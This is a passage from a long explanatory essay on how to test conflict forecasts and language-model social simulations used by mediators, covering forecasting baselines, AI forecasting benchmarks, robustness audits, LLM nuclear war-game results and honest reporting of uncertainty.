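That test needs a demanding baseline. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) points out that countries already at war, such as Yemen, top the index because recent conflict is the strongest predictor of future violence. A list of last year's wars could produce a similar top ten. It is more informative to look only at countries that were at peace when the forecast came out, and check whether fighting began in the ones the index ranked highest.

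### Why new conflicts are harder to predict

Corrado Scognamillo, who works in UNDP's crisis-risk unit, also considers all models unreliable for forecasting the onset of a new conflict (quoted in The Economist, *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, 2026). His team finds only three public models useful, among them VIEWS and ACLED's CAST, and only where strife is already under way.

Much of the trouble comes from the data. Poverty and weak institutions make a country more prone to war, but they change too slowly to explain why fighting begins in May rather than three years later. According to Mittermaier and colleagues, the only detailed and fast-changing data available are often records of past violence, which contain only zeros for a peaceful place. Their model gave a grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, less than a 1 percent chance of deaths in months when fighting killed a significant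 number of people there.

Conflict onsets are also rare, so a model has few examples to learn from, and countries in very similar circumstances often have different outcomes. Three or four people may make the final decision to fight and keep it secret. Scognamillo suggests that data can miss the true trigger, because growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people see it.

Rarity also lowers precision. If war breaks out in 3 of 150 peaceful countries in a year, a model that catches 80 percent of the outbreaks and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other countries would flag about 17 countries to find two or three wars. About six in seven warnings would be false.

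Forecasts of continuing wars mostly rely on violence continuing as before, and they go wrong when the war changes course. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tested a model on the first months of 2015 and found that it did rather well for three months, then drastically worse in April. Nigeria had begun an offensive against Boko Haram in February, and as violence fell in the northeast, the model's false alarms there multiplied. Updating a forecast helps, but the update may come after the escalation. PRIO (2025) reported that VIEWS more than doubled its projection of deaths in Sudan in 2026 within a single month, as the situation there was rapidly getting worse. The new projection is useful for planning aid deliveries but came too late to help prevent the escalation.

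### AI forecasters in 2026

General-purpose AI has recently caught up with very good human forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026 by the forecasting website Metaculus, compared a team of ten leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but had been 20 points a year before that.

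A separate contest, ForecastBench, has produced similar results. It compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

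Matching the best humans doesn't guarantee beating a baseline. Some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, which reflects what people betting on the event believe. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than if they had copied the price they saw, and that none demonstrably did better. Few markets exist on whether a particular ceasefire will hold in a particular province, so a conflict analyst usually has no price to copy.

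These results matter for conflict work because an office that needs a probability by tomorrow, and can't hire ten professional forecasters, now has a serious alternative in AI models. Nemkova's poor results came from much older models, so they are weak evidence of what current ones can do with access to the news. According to The Economist, ForecastBench draws on ACLED's conflict data for some of its questions.

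A tie shows only relative skill, though, and two forecasters can tie because both are bad. Typical questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 round concerned Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing. Both companies get more news coverage than a remote district of Chad. Average scores over hundreds of questions also reveal little about how well a forecaster predicts rare events such as the outbreak of a war. A bot could match the professionals overall but do better or worse than them on the questions that matter to a peace mission.

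Much of the difficulty in early warning is thinking to ask about a place before anyone else is worried about it, and then revising the answer as reports arrive. Forecasting contests, however, give entrants the questions. Metaculus's usual bot tournaments also don't require entrants to update their forecasts (Metaculus, 2026).

### A 20 percent chance in Iran

In May 2026 The Economist asked RAND, an American think tank, for a forecast from its new AI system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting. The system put the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026 at 20 percent, higher than many experts would have put it. It had no classified intelligence. RAND staff normally vet the inputs and output for a government client, but they had not done so for this forecast. RAND's head of prediction technology, Anthony Vassalo, nevertheless described the system as "the better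 crystal ball" that policymakers had long wanted.

Whether the regime survives the year or falls, the outcome can't show that RAND's 20 percent forecast of collapse was right, because the forecast allowed for both. If a rival forecast had said 2 percent, survival would give RAND a Brier score of 0.04 and the rival 0.0004, while collapse would give them 0.64 and 0.96. Survival is the more likely outcome under both forecasts, but it would hardly help to choose between them because the probabilities they gave it, 80 and 98 percent, are close. Even if ten independent events were each forecast at 20 percent and none happened, there would be some doubt about whether the forecasts were too high, since correct forecasts would produce that result about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

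Other opinions can at least show whether RAND's figure is unusual. *Iranian regime change*, by a member of the forecasting group Sentinel, uses the history of countries around Iran to estimate a base rate of 2 to 4 percent a year, before allowing for recent events. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that US intelligence had judged regime change unlikely whether the war with Iran was short or long. RAND's figure is at least five times Sentinel's base rate, but still compatible with "unlikely". A war is a good reason to go above a base rate, but how far above is a matter of judgment.

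The wording could also make the question hard to score. By March 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei had already succeeded his late father as supreme leader. Presumably another succession within the family wouldn't count as "replacement", but it is unclear whether a military council that kept the constitution would. RAND has asked more precise questions. For example, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025) had a deadline of 1 August 2025. Ninety people made forecasts, and RAND settled the question as soon as the answer was known.

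A few hundred of the system's past forecasts, with their outcomes and some baselines for comparison, would show how far to trust it when it gives a 20 percent chance. Until a buyer has seen that record, its estimate is best treated as one more opinion. RAND's own advice to intelligence agencies, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), is similarly cautious and recommends that forecasting supplement analysts' established methods rather than replace them.

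A single correct forecast also proves little. ACLED told The Economist that CAST had correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023. But CAST makes many such forecasts, and its makers are more likely to remember the correct ones. The UN's migration agency predicted that drought, floods and fighting would displace 304,362 people in Somalia in the three months from April 2026. Less than three weeks into that period, one of its data scientists thought the figure might be only a few percent off, but it could not be checked until July, when the three months were over.

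### Warnings that change the outcome

In the example of the hundred districts, the second model gave ten districts a 60 percent chance of violence and only four turned violent, so it looked overconfident. But suppose the office had sent mediators to those ten districts because of the forecast, and they had prevented violence in two. Without the mediators, six districts would have turned violent, matching the 60 percent forecast. The score is the same whether the model was overconfident or the mediators prevented violence, so nobody can tell which happened without knowing what the mediators achieved.

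A correct warning can look like a false alarm if it prompts action that prevents the conflict. But a vendor could claim every false alarm as a war prevented, and then none would count against the model. Anyone who makes this claim should have to name the action, show that it followed the warning, and explain how it could have worked in the time available. In many cases, no one will have acted. Early-warning specialists complain of a gap between warning and response, and *Preventing climate-change related conflict*, a brief from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), argues that AI alone won't close it.

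VIEWS has little chance of making such a correction. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a UN-managed fund, states that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, but that the team rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. The exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which aims to feed the forecasts automatically into the agency's decision-making. If that works, it will at least create a record of which warnings led to a response.

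With a record of where officials acted, a tester can separately score the places where nobody did. This helps, but officials tend to act where they are most worried, so the places they left alone are probably safer for reasons missing from the model. When an office has enough mediators for only half of the districts at similar risk, it can allow a fairer comparison by choosing between them by lot. Testers can then check the forecast against what happened in the districts that got no mediators. The office has to leave half of the districts without help however it chooses, though choosing by lot may seem heartless.

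Forecasters can also state whether a forecast assumes that no one will intervene or allows for the usual response. A 60 percent chance of violence means something different in each case. Confusing the two causes errors when developers retrain the model. If mediators keep calming the districts that show a certain warning sign, the sign will look harmless in the new data, and the retrained model will no longer give warnings based on it.

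Warnings can also cause the violence they predict. Scognamillo fears that a forecast of unrest will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance, whether or not the forecast has any merit. If the crackdown starts a riot, the forecast counts as correct. Forecasts can also draw unwelcome attention to people who have just become vulnerable, and the UN's migration agency published its Somalia forecast in less geographical detail than it had available.

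## Testing answers to what-if questions

Suppose a simulation shows a rebel group coming to talks after the mediator offers a local ceasefire. If the mediator never makes the offer, nothing that happens later can confirm the result. If she makes it and the group comes, the group might have come anyway. Unlike a forecast, the answer to a what-if question is a difference between two futures:

effect = Y(offer) − Y(no offer)

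Here Y is 1 if the group attends and 0 if it stays away. Only one of the two terms ever becomes observable.

Testers therefore rely on indirect checks, starting with the cheapest, since a model that fails an early check doesn't need the expensive ones.

### Two rules that fit the same history

A match with past events is weaker evidence that a model works than it looks, though vendors often present it as proof. Suppose a rebel group attended talks in six of the past 24 months. In each of those six months, the group had just lost territory and the government, which prefers to negotiate from strength, had just offered to release prisoners. Neither happened in the other 18 months. If one team's model uses the rule "the group attends when it loses territory" and another's uses "the group attends when the government offers to release prisoners", both models reproduce all 24 months perfectly.

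The mediator now asks what would happen if the government offered prisoners while the front line was quiet. The territory rule predicts that the group stays away, and the prisoner rule predicts that it comes. To find out which rule is right, the teams need data from a month in which the government offered prisoners but the front line didn't move, or the reverse, because another ten years of data in which the two happened together wouldn't help.

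Modellers call this problem equifinality. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) describe the usual remedy in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, which is to make the model reproduce several patterns at different scales at once. A model of the talks might have to match which commanders attended, how long they stayed and what their fighters did meanwhile. This eliminates many bad rules, and when the rules are written down, a tester can at least list those that remain. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, so its flaws can go unnoticed while it keeps producing plausible totals.

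A language model may also repeat history from its training text instead of simulating it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, warn that these models can replay past events this way, or reproduce a published finding that the researcher then mistakes for a discovery. A simulation of Northern Ireland in the 1990s that ends in a power-sharing agreement is therefore weak evidence that the simulation works, because the model may be repeating what happened.

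Testers can disguise a historical conflict by changing the names, dates and geography, then ask the language model which conflict the scenario describes. If it answers correctly, the disguise has failed. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the disguise worked, because the model may still use what it learned about the conflict without being able to identify it. Events that happened after the model's training data ends are safer test cases, but there are never many of them, and the next version of the model will probably have been trained on accounts of them.

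### Checking that the code does what its authors meant

Rule-based modelling had its own replication crisis before language models arrived. According to Larooij and Törnberg, researchers could almost never reproduce each other's models, and some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

A tester can work out a tiny case by hand, such as Granovetter's 100 rioters, and compare the result with the program's output. She can also try extreme inputs. If the rebels attend talks just as often when the government offers nothing as when it offers everything they asked for, something is probably wrong.

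Language models can also produce transcripts that read well but describe something impossible, such as a commander releasing the same ten prisoners twice. Taillandier and colleagues cite early experiments in which simulated agents conversed sensibly while making false claims about what they owned. They recommend a ledger, a part of the program that counts money, prisoners or trucks and rejects any transaction that doesn't add up.

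Running the same simulation with and without the language model also helps. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated market of AI companies, customers and regulators. Written rules control the companies and regulators in one mode, and a language model controls them in the other. A result that appears in both modes probably comes from the structure of the market rather than the language model. Dave and colleagues present their simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

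These checks establish that the program matches its description. A program can match its description perfectly and still be wrong about the war.

### Comparing the agents with real people

Simulated people can now talk convincingly. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants pairs of Reddit discussions on the same topic, one real and one written by a language model. The 203 participants who passed the attention checks made 1,205 judgements and mistook the AI discussion for the human one in 39 percent of them, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They identified the human discussion 66 percent of the time when GPT-4o had written the other one, but only 56 percent of the time when Llama 3 had.

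Bouleimen and colleagues call this promising for social simulation. But the participants judged how the discussions read, not whether a real group would have ended up with the same opinions. The best judges also noticed that the AI discussions lacked sarcasm, were too polite and contained too much agreement. This is worrying for anyone simulating peace talks, where agreement is usually the outcome being studied.

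Taillandier and colleagues call it the "fluency fallacy" to judge a simulated decision by how well the agent explains it. They propose hiding the explanations and showing evaluators only what the agents did, such as how they voted or what they handed over. They also describe a wider "micro-to-macro validity gap", in which a flaw in single replies becomes a habit of the agent, other agents react to it, and the group reaches an outcome that looks plausible but has little to do with how real groups behave. Some flaws grow, as when a rumour invented by one agent enters the other agents' memories. Others make the agents increasingly alike.

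The second kind is harder to notice, but there is a fair amount of evidence for it. Studies reviewed by Taillandier and colleagues found that agents with different personas drift towards the same generic, socially acceptable answers. Training a chatbot to be polite and safe seems to strengthen the effect. It is worse for people who are little written about online in English, such as traditional rural communities outside the West. Attempts to force more distinctive characters tend to produce caricatures. Dave and colleagues cite separate work by Wu and colleagues that also found too little variation, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists the lack of behavioural diversity among the main concerns about the method.

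Granovetter's model of a crowd shows why leaving out differences between people can ruin a result even if the average is right. Each of the 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Everyone ends up rioting because their thresholds differ. If they all had the average threshold, 49.5, nobody would start. A survey of average attitudes would find no difference between the two crowds.

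To track whether agents become more alike during a run, Taillandier and colleagues propose an index:

DHI(t) = 1 − Var(X_t) / Var(X_0)

X_t is an attitude measured in the agents at step t, and Var is its variance across them. If the variance in willingness to accept a ceasefire falls from 400 to 40, the index is 0.9. Real negotiators sometimes converge too, so a high value does not prove a fault, but it is a reason to look at human data. The index also does not detect agents that were too similar from the start.

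Taillandier and colleagues also propose replacing the talking agents with random substitutes. Each substitute makes the same choices as often as the original agent did, but ignores everyone else. If the group outcome stays the same, the conversations contributed nothing to it. The researchers offer these proposals as ideas for future testing and have not measured anything with them.

### Reproducing experiments and policy changes

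The strongest available test is to have a model predict the effect of a real action when its builders don't know the answer. If an office had drawn lots to decide which districts received mediators, the difference in violence between districts with and without them would answer a what-if question. Someone outside the team would withhold that answer from the builders, give them only information about the situation before the mediators arrived, and compare the model's estimated difference with the real one.

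A good result would show that the model was right about mediators in those districts in that year, but it would be weaker evidence about a prisoner exchange in another province. Peace processes also provide few such experiments, because officials seldom choose at random where to act.

Laboratory experiments are more plentiful, but their results are published, so a language model's training data may include them. A tester can change the experiment so that the published result no longer applies, then check whether the simulated participants change their behaviour in the direction expected under the new conditions.

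Researchers can also put people and language models through the same invented crisis. Lamparth and colleagues did this with national security experts, using a confrontation between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' decisions depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. The experts were only playing a game, but they at least resembled the people the models were supposed to represent.

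Few builders test their simulations this rigorously. In March 2025 Larooij and Törnberg searched for studies that try to reproduce human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents, and found 35. They sorted the evidence offered for these simulations into five kinds: someone's judgement that the behaviour looked right, resemblance to a well-known social pattern, similarity to an earlier model, comparison with data from people, and internal consistency. Their minimum standard is that a test must concern what the model is meant to explain, use data from people or an experiment registered in advance, and give a result that holds over several runs.

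They conclude that studies often relied on whether the behaviour looked plausible, or on measures only loosely connected to the mechanism in question. One researcher classified all the studies, so another might have classified some differently. Hua and colleagues, whose simulation of international politics was among the 35, asked experts whether each country's decisions, including military ones, were stable, rational and in keeping with its profile. This usefully tests whether the simulation agrees with experts, but an office that wants the experts' opinion can ask them directly.

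### A simulation that agreed with the theory

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, simulated a town of 25 language-model agents, split into two groups, to test whether threats to safety and resources ("realistic" threats) or threats to values and traditions ("symbolic" threats) do more to cause hostility. They repeatedly inserted statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" into the agents' perceptions and memories. Some agents got one kind of threat, some got both and some got neither. The simulation covered three days in the town.

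Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as much as symbolic threat, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 in the statistical model. When both were present, symbolic threat added almost nothing. Friendly contact between the groups, which nobody had programmed, was followed by less hostility.

To check the simulation, Abdurahman and colleagues asked the agents whether they felt threatened. They also found separate patterns in the language model's internal activity for the two kinds of threat and for hostility. Artificially strengthening the hostility pattern made the responses more hostile. They repeated the runs with different random seeds, and they compared simulated hiring decisions in the town with published research on discrimination and found similar biases.

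Much of this evidence is circular, because agents told that they feel threatened will usually say so when asked. The internal patterns are more informative, since they show that the language model distinguishes between the two ideas and that the distinction affects its output, but a model could learn that distinction from books about conflict. The research on hiring discrimination has been published, as have many studies reporting that contact between groups reduces hostility. A language model that had learned these findings from its training text would pass the same checks as one that captured how people behave.

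The main result is not circular in this way, because nobody told the agents that realistic threats matter more, and earlier studies of people disagreed about it. But no human data in the study confirm it. The simulation may be repeating existing knowledge where it agrees with it, and its findings beyond that knowledge have no support yet. Abdurahman and colleagues used a Mistral model because popular ones such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. This was sensible for studying conflict, but the amount of hostility in the simulation depends partly on which model they chose.

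They acknowledge most of this, saying that the findings reflect the language model's mostly Western outlook and that simulations should complement human data, not replace them. They propose a good next step, in which researchers would match a simulation to a real place, use it to predict what should happen there if realistic threats dominate, and then look for that pattern in field data. The test would be even better if the researchers published the predicted pattern before checking the field data.

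### Robustness audits

A robustness audit checks whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the prompts, language model, settings and assumptions. Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) that conclusions drawn from a simulation should be no stronger than its audit supports.

Ye and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Ye and colleagues had language-model agents play ten rounds, and ran each version of the game 30 times. They told every agent that it was strategic and wanted as many points as possible. The versions differed only in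 whether this description was laid out as a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list or a table.

With GPT-5.2 playing both sides, agents described in a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents described in prose. The gap between layouts was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2, so an office that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout had little effect.

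Other choices had little effect. Changing how the program presented the history of the game mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, of 100 agents arguing on a social network, doubling the number of recommended posts made the agents interact slightly more with their own side, but changing how much they remembered had no detectable effect. Nobody could have predicted all these results, so testers have to try the changes.

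Ye and colleagues distinguish between changes to the situation and changes to its presentation. If rebels in the simulation accept an offer when the road opens in two weeks but not when it opens in two months, the difference is not a defect, and the mediator may want to know that acceptance depends on the timing. If they accept the offer when it is written in prose but not when it is set out in a table, the difference comes from the software. Before running anything, the team should classify each change and write down the criteria for deciding whether the result holds. Ye and colleagues then give the result one of four labels: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

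Modellers have three main objections to these audits. The first is that every method is sensitive to something. Ye and colleagues agree, and point out that other fields have developed standard ways to handle this. The second is cost. They reply that a team exploring ideas can do a small audit, while anyone advising on policy should do the most thorough one. The third, and the hardest to answer, is that simulated people are not people, so no audit can turn their behaviour into evidence about society. Ye and colleagues reply partly that researchers already use these simulations to evaluate policies, which is true but doesn't justify the practice. Their stronger argument is that a result that survives an audit deserves more weight than one that doesn't, though less than evidence from people.

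An audit can't detect an error that every version shares. If all the large language models were trained on the same books about what rebels want, they may give a simulated rebel those aims under every prompt and in every layout.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

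On every turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's move, announce an intention and choose an action, which doesn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions are described in words and range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scores them from −95 to 1,000 but doesn't show the models the scores. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the program sometimes replaces a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and the opponent can't tell that this was an accident.

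The clearest evidence that the choice of model affects the result comes from a scenario about defending an ally. When Claude played against Gemini, the crisis peaked at 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played against Claude, it peaked at 575, in the range of battlefield nuclear use. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, at 125, in 40 turns. An office that used only GPT-5.2 might have reported that the crisis was stable.

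These were single games, so luck may explain part of the difference. But across the whole tournament, the models also differed in the share of games in which they reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
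| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is easy to misread. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule then escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. Payne explains this in the main text, but in some footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose it. Anyone building a similar tool should log the agent's choice separately from the action the program carried out.

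The scenario mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but when there was one, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Payne thinks the deadline was responsible but acknowledges he can't be sure, because the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too.

None of this shows how real leaders would behave, since no people played. Some of the aggression may also come from the rules. The side that chooses the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead wins the game. A side that makes a concession usually loses territory, which may explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for making one. Payne found this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and highly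 tolerant of risk. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. That is a good argument that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show that the models, rather than the game, caused the high overall level of escalation.

The games also provide little evidence about current models. Payne expected newer versions to replace the three he tested shortly, and they have. His results give no reason to expect the next version from the same company to play the same way, so an office has to repeat its tests whenever the language model changes.

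### Comparing models built separately

If two teams build models of the same conflict without seeing each other's work and get the same answer, that answer is more credible. Suppose each model picks the better of two options 70 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 49 percent of cases and both wrong in 9 percent, so when they agree they are right 84 percent of the time (0.49 / 0.58). If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 70 percent.

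Most pairs of models will be only partly independent. Two teams that use the same language model, or fit their rules to the same list of reported attacks, share many errors. A rule-based model and a language-model simulation make a better pair, especially if one team works from interviews and the other from event data. Even when two models agree, both may contain a mistake that everyone who studies the conflict makes. Disagreement is often more useful, because the teams can trace it to an assumption and ask someone who knows the country which version is right.

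### Why some researchers are optimistic

Researchers who favour these methods mostly accept the criticisms. Larooij and Törnberg themselves say that validation is difficult but not inherently impossible. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, says to expect a lot of overinterpreted noise, but argues that predicting what people will do is valuable enough to justify working out a rigorous method. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) give fellow agent-based modellers both their worries about language models and ways to use them productively.

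Payne makes the most ambitious case, arguing that language models can play thousands of crises, which no group of officials could do. He adds that this works only if researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. His tournament doesn't establish that, because it has no human players to compare the models with.

Simulations can also be compared with the alternative, a mediator's intuition. Her intuition about an offer she never makes is as untestable as a simulation's answer, and nobody checks whether the layout of her briefing papers affects it. But she has usually met the people concerned, and she can tell colleagues why she expects a refusal.

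Taillandier and colleagues suggest a reasonable division by purpose. They see high practical value in training games and accept careful exploration of ideas. For explaining causes, they would give the language model only a limited role inside a conventional model. They consider precise predictions of a policy's effects unsupported at present. Choosing between two offers doesn't require that much precision, but it still requires a trustworthy estimate of which is better.

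### A test plan for the prisoner exchange

Take the mediator who wants to know whether to propose a prisoner exchange before or after a road reopens. The simulation has four agents, for the government, two armed groups and the mediator. Before any runs, the team writes down the claim it will test: both armed groups are more likely to attend talks within 60 days if she proposes the exchange first. The quantity of interest is

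D = P(both attend | exchange first) − P(both attend | road first)

The mediator says that a lead of less than 15 percentage points wouldn't change her mind, so 15 points becomes the minimum. This minimum determines how many runs are needed. With n runs for each option, chance alone can move D by up to about 1.96 × √(0.5/n) in either direction, at the usual 95 percent level. Fifty runs, the Concordia Simulation Builder's limit, give a margin of about 20 points, which is wider than the minimum lead. Two hundred runs give a margin of about 10. The margin covers only the randomness inside the program and doesn't show whether the program resembles the conflict.

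The thresholds below are illustrations, and another office might reasonably choose stricter ones. Someone outside the team keeps a dated copy.

| Test | What the team does | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Counts prisoners and trucks at every step, and checks 20 transcripts by hand | No impossible events, and fewer than 2% of replies unreadable |
| Agents | Presents 20 real past offers that the builders have not seen, with names and dates changed | At least 15 replies match the real ones, and at least 3 more than a rule that repeats the group's previous answer |
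| Variation | Compares replies to ten new offers with those of six people who have negotiated with the groups | Simulated replies vary at least half as much as the six people's |
| Held-back cases | Uses eight pairs of similar past talks, where one mediator put the exchange first and another the road, and the groups came in only one of the two | The model picks the right one in at least 7 pairs |
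| Robustness | Tries three companies' language models, three layouts for the personas and two ways of presenting past talks, 18 versions in all | D averages at least 15 points for each language model and is positive in at least 16 versions |
| Second model | A separate team builds a rule-based model without seeing the first | It also favours the exchange first |

Random guessing would get at least seven of the eight pairs right only about 3.5 percent of the time. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because the mediators' reasons for choosing the order may also have affected who came.

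The team also runs every version and option with the road opening after two weeks and after two months. If the answer changes, the result holds only for a particular opening date, and any report of it has to include that date. The robustness test takes more than a million requests to language models (18 versions × 2 options × 2 dates × 200 runs × 4 agents × 20 steps per run). An office that can't afford this can drop some versions, but it should list the ones it dropped.

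The plan also specifies what the team will do after each result. If the code fails, the team repairs it and starts again. If D is negative on average for any one of the language models, the team treats the result as sensitive to implementation and gives the mediator no recommendation. If the model fails any other test, the team may use the transcripts to think of questions for the real parties, but may not report which option did better. The model must pass every test before the team may tell the mediator that proposing the exchange first did better in the simulation, by how much and under which conditions.

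The most likely obstacle is that nobody can find eight suitable pairs of past talks. The plan should count a missing test as a failure, because otherwise the team will be tempted to skip the tests that look hardest.

If the mediator proposes the prisoner exchange first, the team can test part of the simulation. Before she proposes it, the team writes down what the simulated groups usually do in the ten days after the proposal, such as asking for a list of names or demanding that the other side release its prisoners first. If the real groups do something quite different, the team should stop using the model for the rest of the talks.

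## Reading results without false confidence

A simulation can pass all its tests and still mislead the person who acts on its result. False confidence, which is more certainty than the evidence warrants, often arises after the last run, when people chart the output, summarise it in a sentence and then use it to make a decision.

### 62 percent, plus or minus one

In an invented example, an office wants to know whether unrest will break out in a capital city if the government ends its fuel subsidy. It runs a simulation 10,000 times, and unrest occurs in 6,200 of the runs, or 62 percent. At the usual 95 percent level, the sampling error is

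1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0095

or about one percentage point either way.

The model also needs a number for how readily people join a protest once their neighbours have joined, and Granovetter's riot example showed how much such a number can affect the outcome. Nobody has measured it in this country, so the builders chose a value in the middle of the range they thought plausible. Unrest occurs in 35 percent of runs with the lowest plausible value and in 80 percent with the highest.

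The one-point margin covers only the randomness inside the program. A million runs would shrink it to a tenth of a point but would not narrow the range from 35 to 80, because running the program more often adds no information about the capital.

A misleading briefing would put it like this:

> Based on 10,000 simulations, there is a 62 percent chance (±1) of unrest in the capital if the subsidy ends.

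An honest one might read:

> The model cannot show whether ending the subsidy would lead to unrest. Unrest occurred in 35 to 80 percent of runs, depending on how readily people were assumed to join their neighbours' protests. Nobody has measured this here, but a survey could narrow the range.

The first version gets the arithmetic right but presents a share of runs as the probability of an event in a real city. The second is better, but its range reflects only one uncertain assumption, and others could widen it. Marwala, United Nations University's rector, argues that "70% likely" is much more useful with the reasons, the assumptions and the weakest evidence. He also favours methods that can label a case as undetermined.

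A modeller who finds a range this wide unhelpful could weight the plausible values and report an average, as long as the briefing explains who chose the weights and why. Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. If moving medical supplies to the capital is worthwhile whenever the chance of unrest is above 20 percent, then moving them is worthwhile at both ends of the range. If the cut-off is 50 percent, the decision depends on the unmeasured number, and the office should pay for a survey instead of more runs.

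### How a result gains certainty

Some evidence suggests that officials would find "10,000 simulations" more persuasive than they should. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events and offices with government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how well a development programme would work, saw study results, and estimated again. They paid too little attention to confidence intervals, and the 95 percent ranges they gave after seeing the results were 31 percent narrower than they should have been. They responded better to information about precision when it was presented as a sample size.

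Trusting larger samples served the participants well, because in a study of real households a larger sample does mean more evidence. The number of simulation runs looks like a sample size but isn't evidence about the world in the same way. Vivalt and Coville didn't test simulations, so the danger that readers will confuse the two is an inference, though a fairly safe one. They also found that people changed their minds more after good news than after bad, which should worry an office hoping to hear that its ceasefire offer will work.

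*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested how numerical and verbal probabilities affected the decisions of 407 national security professionals. Those who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who saw verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information. This result is surprising because many intelligence professionals believe that percentages make a guess look scientific, and in 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use them to express likelihood.

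So replacing "62 percent" with "likely" may not make readers more careful, because words cause misunderstandings too. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that readers understood evidence-based probability terms better than the official ones used by the UN's climate panel and by US and British intelligence. But the experiment with security professionals compared ways of expressing an analyst's judgement, so it doesn't show that a computer's "62.3 percent" is harmless. If the range is 35 to 80 percent, the result should be reported without the decimal.

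Maps can also make results look more certain than they are. If a map turns red at 60 percent, a district at 61 looks quite different from its neighbour at 59, although either figure might move by 20 points under another assumption. A district whose estimate is based on three news reports gets the same solid colour as one based on three hundred.

Fluent explanations add to the false confidence, because a language model that explains why a simulated commander refused could have explained his acceptance just as fluently.

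As a briefing moves up the hierarchy, "unrest occurred in 35 to 80 percent of runs" becomes "the model suggests that unrest is more likely than not", and the minister reads "AI predicts unrest". A separate paragraph of caveats is easy to delete, so the range belongs in the same sentence as the result. Even the person who first drafts the briefing may neglect the range, because senior officials often rely on briefings by people much like those who neglected confidence intervals in Vivalt and Coville's experiments.

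Organisations also have a motive to let this happen. An office that sends help to one district and not another will face accusations of favouritism, and a computed ranking seems to be nobody's choice. Marwala calls quiet deference to machine output "algorithmic superstition". In the subsidy example, though, somebody set the value for how readily people join in, and that choice alone could move the result by 45 points.

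### Following wrong advice

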